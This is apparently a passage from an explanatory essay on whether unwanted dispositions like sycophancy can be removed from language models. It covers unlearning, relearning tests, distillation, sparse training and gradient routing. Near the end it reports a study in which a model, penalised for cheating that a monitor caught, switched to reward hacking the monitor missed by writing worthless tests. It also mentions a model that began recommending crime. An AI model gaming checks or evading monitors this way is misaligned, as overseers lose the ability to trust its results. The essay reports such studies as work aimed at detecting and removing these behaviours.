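Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed an indirect test. They collected facts nearly impossible to infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They made Llama-3-8B unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. The retraining data contained none of the test answers, so any correct answers beyond guessing had to come from information still in the weights.

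The researchers tried three unlearning methods. One increases the model's error on the facts to be forgotten while keeping its error low on other text. Another scrambles the model's activations when those facts come up, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same retraining. Much of the accuracy returned even when the unlearning was strong enough to badly damage the model's other knowledge.

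The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, accuracy after retraining stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so it seems that little of the information survived. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes than pretraining. If so, a disposition that a chatbot learned during fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one learned during pretraining, though a single set of birthdays is weak evidence.

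In another experiment, they deliberately hid information behind an override like the one in the Seattle example. They taught a model birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, although the weights that had learned the birthdays were untouched. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

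Ordinary unlearning may work in a similar way. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' activations before and after unlearning in five languages. The activations remained very similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. We would expect this similarity if unlearning mostly changes how the model turns knowledge into answers, but it does not prove that the knowledge is still there.

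Whether forgotten material returns also depends on the kind of further training. Earlier studies had reported that it could return after training on related text, and even on text about other topics. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested the effects of topic and form separately. Training on sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones brought the information back, even when they were about different people or things, but training on sentences about the same subjects in another form did not. Unlearning may therefore suppress a way of answering more than the facts themselves. A company could accidentally restore a suppressed behaviour by training on harmless data with the same form as the forgotten text.

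### The control that never had the behaviour

If sycophancy returns to the engineer's chatbot after fifty training examples, she may conclude that she had only hidden it. But sycophancy may simply be easy to learn, so that fifty examples would teach it to any chatbot. She needs to give the same examples to a chatbot that never had the disposition and compare the two:

savings = 1 − (examples the edited model needs ÷ examples the control needs)

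If the edited model relearns the behaviour from 50 examples and the control needs 500, the savings are 0.9, and much of the mechanism probably survived. If the control also needs 50, the savings are zero, and the quick return is not evidence about what remained.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran an experiment with such a control. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Finally, they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps.

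The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the control, although the two had behaved almost identically beforehand. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean at about the control's pace. A similar experiment, in which models that knew all four operations of arithmetic had to forget multiplication and division, gave the same pattern. So the ease of learning Korean or multiplication can't explain the fast relearning. Something that helped the model relearn remained in the old weights, and no test of its answers would have revealed it.

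### Starting again from fresh weights

The third model in that experiment also suggests a remedy. Distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied standard unlearning methods to a model, then distilled the result into a new network with random weights. The new network kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones far more slowly than the unlearned model did. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model never trained on the material.

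This works because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, and a suppressed ability hardly appears in them. It works less well when the suppression is incomplete. Distillation gave less protection after one unlearning method that left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best method. If the engineer's chatbot still defers to users in subtle ways, a student trained on its outputs would probably learn to do the same.

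Distilling into a completely new network costs a great deal of computing power. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the old weights only partly before distillation:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

α sets how much of the old weights is removed before the student starts training, from none at 0 to all at 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the model was as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch without the unwanted material, and it took 60–80% of the compute.

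Data filtering avoids the problem by leaving the unwanted material out of the training data. Lee and colleagues treat a model trained on perfectly filtered data as the standard for other methods to match. Filtering requires labels for all the pretraining data, whereas their method needed labels for only 0.01% of it. Korean text is easy to filter out, but sycophancy would be much harder, because people agree with one another in all sorts of ordinary text, often politely and often correctly. A chatbot may also learn to defer during later training, when people rate its answers.

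### What a quick return says about many small causes

A behaviour may return quickly under further training because it has many small causes and the engineer missed most of them, but rapid relearning does not show how many causes there are. Take the two invented networks from earlier, one with 200 equal contributions and the other with one large contribution and a hundred small ones. Both have a margin of 2 in favour of agreement. If the engineer trains a late layer to subtract 4 from each margin, both become −2 and both chatbots agree only 12% of the time. Further training can restore the behaviour in either network by weakening the late layer, and there is no reason to expect this to take longer in one than in the other.

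In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining on some facts restored unrelated ones, so the unlearning methods must have hidden many separate facts in a shared way. This resembles the idea that many weights act through a few directions. Deeb and Roger point out that their test could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. Retraining on four groups of facts would then leave the fifth hidden even though the model still contained it, so slow relearning doesn't prove removal either.

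The engineer could combine relearning with deletion to learn whether the causes are few or many. She would delete the most important components in batches, and after each batch she would retrain a copy of the chatbot and calculate the savings. If the savings fell to nearly zero after the first few deletions, a few components probably carried most of what survived. A slow decline over thousands of deletions would suggest many small causes, provided that she ruled out redundancy and made the same deletions in the control model, since general damage also slows learning.

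A suitable control is hard to find for a disposition. Lee and colleagues could train a model that had never seen Korean, but any model trained on human conversation has seen people defer to one another. The engineer could instead start from the same base model and give it later training that never rewards agreement with a mistake. That comparison would measure what the later training had left behind but miss whatever both chatbots inherited from pretraining.

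## Whether the spread comes from how networks are trained

So far the engineer has taken her chatbot's trained weights as given. Ordinary training measures only a network's outputs, so it does not require a behaviour to depend on only a few weights. If that is why her chatbot's disposition depends on so many, a different kind of training might produce a chatbot that is easier to edit.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

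The most direct way to stop a behaviour from spreading across many weights is to give the network few weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models similar to GPT-2 on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every table of weights and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in these models has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary "dense" model.

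Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that still gave the right answer a probability of about 86% when every other part was frozen at its average activation. Dense models that predicted code equally well needed circuits with about 16 times as many connections as sparse ones.

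One task was to close a string, a piece of text inside quotation marks. In Python, a string that opens with a double mark must close with a double mark, and the same goes for single marks. The whole circuit for this task has nine weights, and it works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
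2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching mark.

With the rest of the model frozen, this circuit closed strings almost perfectly. Removing only the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks. The two neurons and the two channels of the attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses only nine of them, so even these parts probably have other functions.

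Another circuit that Gao and colleagues studied determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use the same method but spread it over more parts.

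Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted weights one at a time from two sparse and two dense models and recorded how the average prediction error changed. Both sparse models had a sizeable group of weights whose deletion changed the error by at least 0.0001. One dense model had hardly any such weights, and the sample from the other had none. Sparse training therefore seems to produce fewer causes with larger effects, though some increase in effect size is unavoidable when a model can use only 1% or 2% of its weights.

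They also had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "when the current word is *import* or *from*", and tested the rules on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense ones.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. They had trouble keeping the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge. They do not expect such models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

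They therefore tried using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. They suggest using this method on a narrow range of texts, such as those involving deception. But none of the 20 tasks so far resembles a disposition such as sycophancy.

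### Choosing which weights learn from which data

An engineer could also leave the number of weights alone and control what each of them learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed doing this by blocking some of the changes that training would normally make. In its simplest form, the rule adds one factor to the ordinary training step:

Δwᵢ = −η mᵢ gᵢ

As before, gᵢ is the slope of the error for weight i, and η sets the size of the step. The factor mᵢ is always 1 in ordinary training, but here it depends on both the weight and the text. To confine what the model learns about viruses to one group of weights, the researchers set mᵢ to 0 for all the other weights whenever the text is about viruses. After training, they delete that group.

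Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights. They picked 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and sent what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons badly damaged the model in general. The probability it gave the correct next token fell by a factor of about five on text about dangerous biology and about seven on ordinary educational text.

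Brief further training repaired most of the general damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two biology texts to see how much knowledge returned. Its error on biology remained 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The difference was almost as large when they excluded the 20 chosen words from the measurement, so the neurons had stored more than those words.

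Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, in work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and a small share of the neurons in each layer for the unwanted knowledge, and treated each text according to its label:

| Label of the text | While the model predicts the text | Weights that change |
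|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | All weights are active | Only the reserved weights |
| Wanted | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights |
| Uncertain | All weights are active | All weights |

In the second row, the model is trained to work without the reserved weights, which probably explains why deleting them does less general damage than in the virology experiment.

### What happens to mislabelled data

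If labels were perfect, a developer could leave the unwanted texts out of the training data. Routing is more useful when some of those texts have the wrong label or none. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the reserved weights then "absorb" what the model learns from these texts. Once the reserved weights have learned to predict the labelled texts, they also help predict similar unlabelled ones. That leaves less error to correct, so training does less to teach the other weights the same thing.

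In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Afterwards, the words whose scores depended most strongly on that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, they treated a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, as unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage into the other weights was smaller in larger models, but the largest one tested was still tiny by current standards.

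They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The mislabelling here arose naturally, because articles on medicine or chemistry often contain some biology. At the same level of general knowledge, the routed model knew less biology than a model trained without the biology articles. It also knew less biology than a model whose training left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well, but it kept more knowledge of those three subjects. Restoring its knowledge of biology took seven times as much biology text as after a standard unlearning method. The routed model needed about 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general knowledge.

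These experiments change where a network stores knowledge, but not necessarily how many weights store it. The reserved heads and neurons still contain many weights, each perhaps with a small effect. The engineer can delete them all at once because she knows where they are, so a behaviour with many small causes is no longer hard to remove.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same output but were made in very different ways, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the most interesting ones, and the site mutated and recombined their networks to make the next 15. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

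Kumar and colleagues converted this network into ordinary layers, then gave a second network of the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but they differ internally. Each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture because the only input is a position. In the bred network, these pictures are orderly and mostly symmetrical, with different neurons for features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, they are a disorderly patchwork, and the skull's symmetry appears only at the output.

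The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorts the picture without altering any recognisable feature. Kumar and colleagues chose typical examples that showed each network at its best, and they released the complete set so readers could check.

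Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly when described with different axes, as in the earlier example where 100 neurons became one direction. They changed many weights at once in random combinations. The bred skull still varied in meaningful ways and the copy did not, so a poor choice of axes probably isn't the whole explanation.

The network needs many weights to draw the mouth, even when changing one of them is enough to open it. But an engineer can make that specific change by editing a single weight, which is rarely possible in a network trained in the usual way.

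*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) attributes the difference to what each process rewards. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated pictures, so a network was more likely to have descendants if small changes to it produced something interesting. Gradient descent rewards only a closer match to the target. Lehman and Stanley also repeatedly trained both kinds of network on part of a picture and checked the rest. The bred networks preserved the rest much better, as long as the new training fitted their structure and did not require too large a change at once.

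These networks are all very small, each draws a single picture, and the researchers judged the meaning of the changes by eye. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution toward one fixed target to produce similar disorder, and they do not attribute the disorder to gradient descent itself. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find orderly structure, but only in networks within a narrow range of depth and number of connections.

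Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training goal instead. A second network learns to compress the first network's activations, while the first learns both to do its task and to make its activations easy to compress. This made activations more regular in a network that draws a butterfly. With the same method, a small network similar to a language model learned modular division, reaching 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. The result suggests that some of the disorder is avoidable, although regular activations do not guarantee that single weights have clear roles.

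### Routing a disposition

Neither sparse training nor the Picbreeder comparison has involved a disposition in a chatbot. Researchers have extended routing, first to larger models and then to unwanted behaviour.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At every size, deleting modules gave nearly the same results as leaving the subjects out of the training data. In another test, on models with 800 million weights, half of the training data had no label. After deletion, these models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Filtering missed all the unlabelled texts, and models trained on the filtered data predicted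 text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking, the tendency to get a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They added two sets of new neurons to an existing model and kept its original weights fixed. When a monitor flagged an answer as cheating, they updated only one set, the "forget" neurons. Otherwise they updated both sets. They also trained the model with the forget neurons switched off, on tasks where it could not cheat. At the end, they deleted the forget neurons.

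In the main experiment, a model with eight billion weights had to write code that combined given numbers to reach a target, along with a test of its solution. It could cheat by writing a test that anything would pass, or in subtler ways that the monitor always missed. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to a kind the monitor missed and used it in about 26% of answers. With routing, the model wrote worthless tests in up to 38% of answers before the researchers deleted the added neurons, but almost never cheated afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems honestly than before training. When the researchers added and deleted the same neurons without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers.

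This experiment is weak evidence for absorption, because the obvious kind of cheating already earned full marks and the model did not have to learn subtler kinds. A second experiment avoids this problem. Ward and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on records of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 new tasks. A model trained only on the honest records cheated on about 30%, and one trained with the extra neurons but without routing cheated on about 80%.

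That experiment had only one training run per method, and without the prompt to cheat, most methods gave similarly low rates. It is also unclear why routing worked. Shilov and colleagues had found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, but Ward and colleagues saw no such clear separation in exploratory tests with small models. They also report that routing can make the model somewhat worse at the intended task, because the forget neurons may learn useful things that are lost when those neurons are removed.

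### Behaviour that nobody thought to label

Routing can separate only what someone has identified before or during training. Nobody had identified general malice as a risk when a model was trained on bad car maintenance advice, but the model went on to recommend robbing a bank. A monitor for sycophancy would not be expected to flag that advice, so the change would have spread through the ordinary weights.

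Even a named disposition such as sycophancy can be hard to label, because a monitor can't flag a sycophantic answer without detecting that the user is wrong. Sycophancy can also be hard to separate from useful abilities, because the chatbot must represent the user's beliefs to answer well. If the reserved weights learn to do this too, deleting them will make the chatbot less useful.

Absorption might make up for missing labels, but only if the labelled cases have enough in common with the unlabelled ones. This is doubtful for sycophancy, because the earlier experiments suggest that the word covers several distinct behaviours. Labelling one kind of deference may therefore do little to gather the other kinds into the same weights.

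Ward and colleagues routed only what the new neurons learned, so a tendency already in the original weights stays there, although the new neurons may learn to counteract it. The engineer could try routing on her existing chatbot if its sycophancy comes mostly from later training, but if it comes mostly from pretraining, she would need to train a new model with routing from the start. She should then test the model on kinds of deference that her monitor never flagged, because a low rate on the flagged kinds would not show whether the others were also in the weights she deleted.
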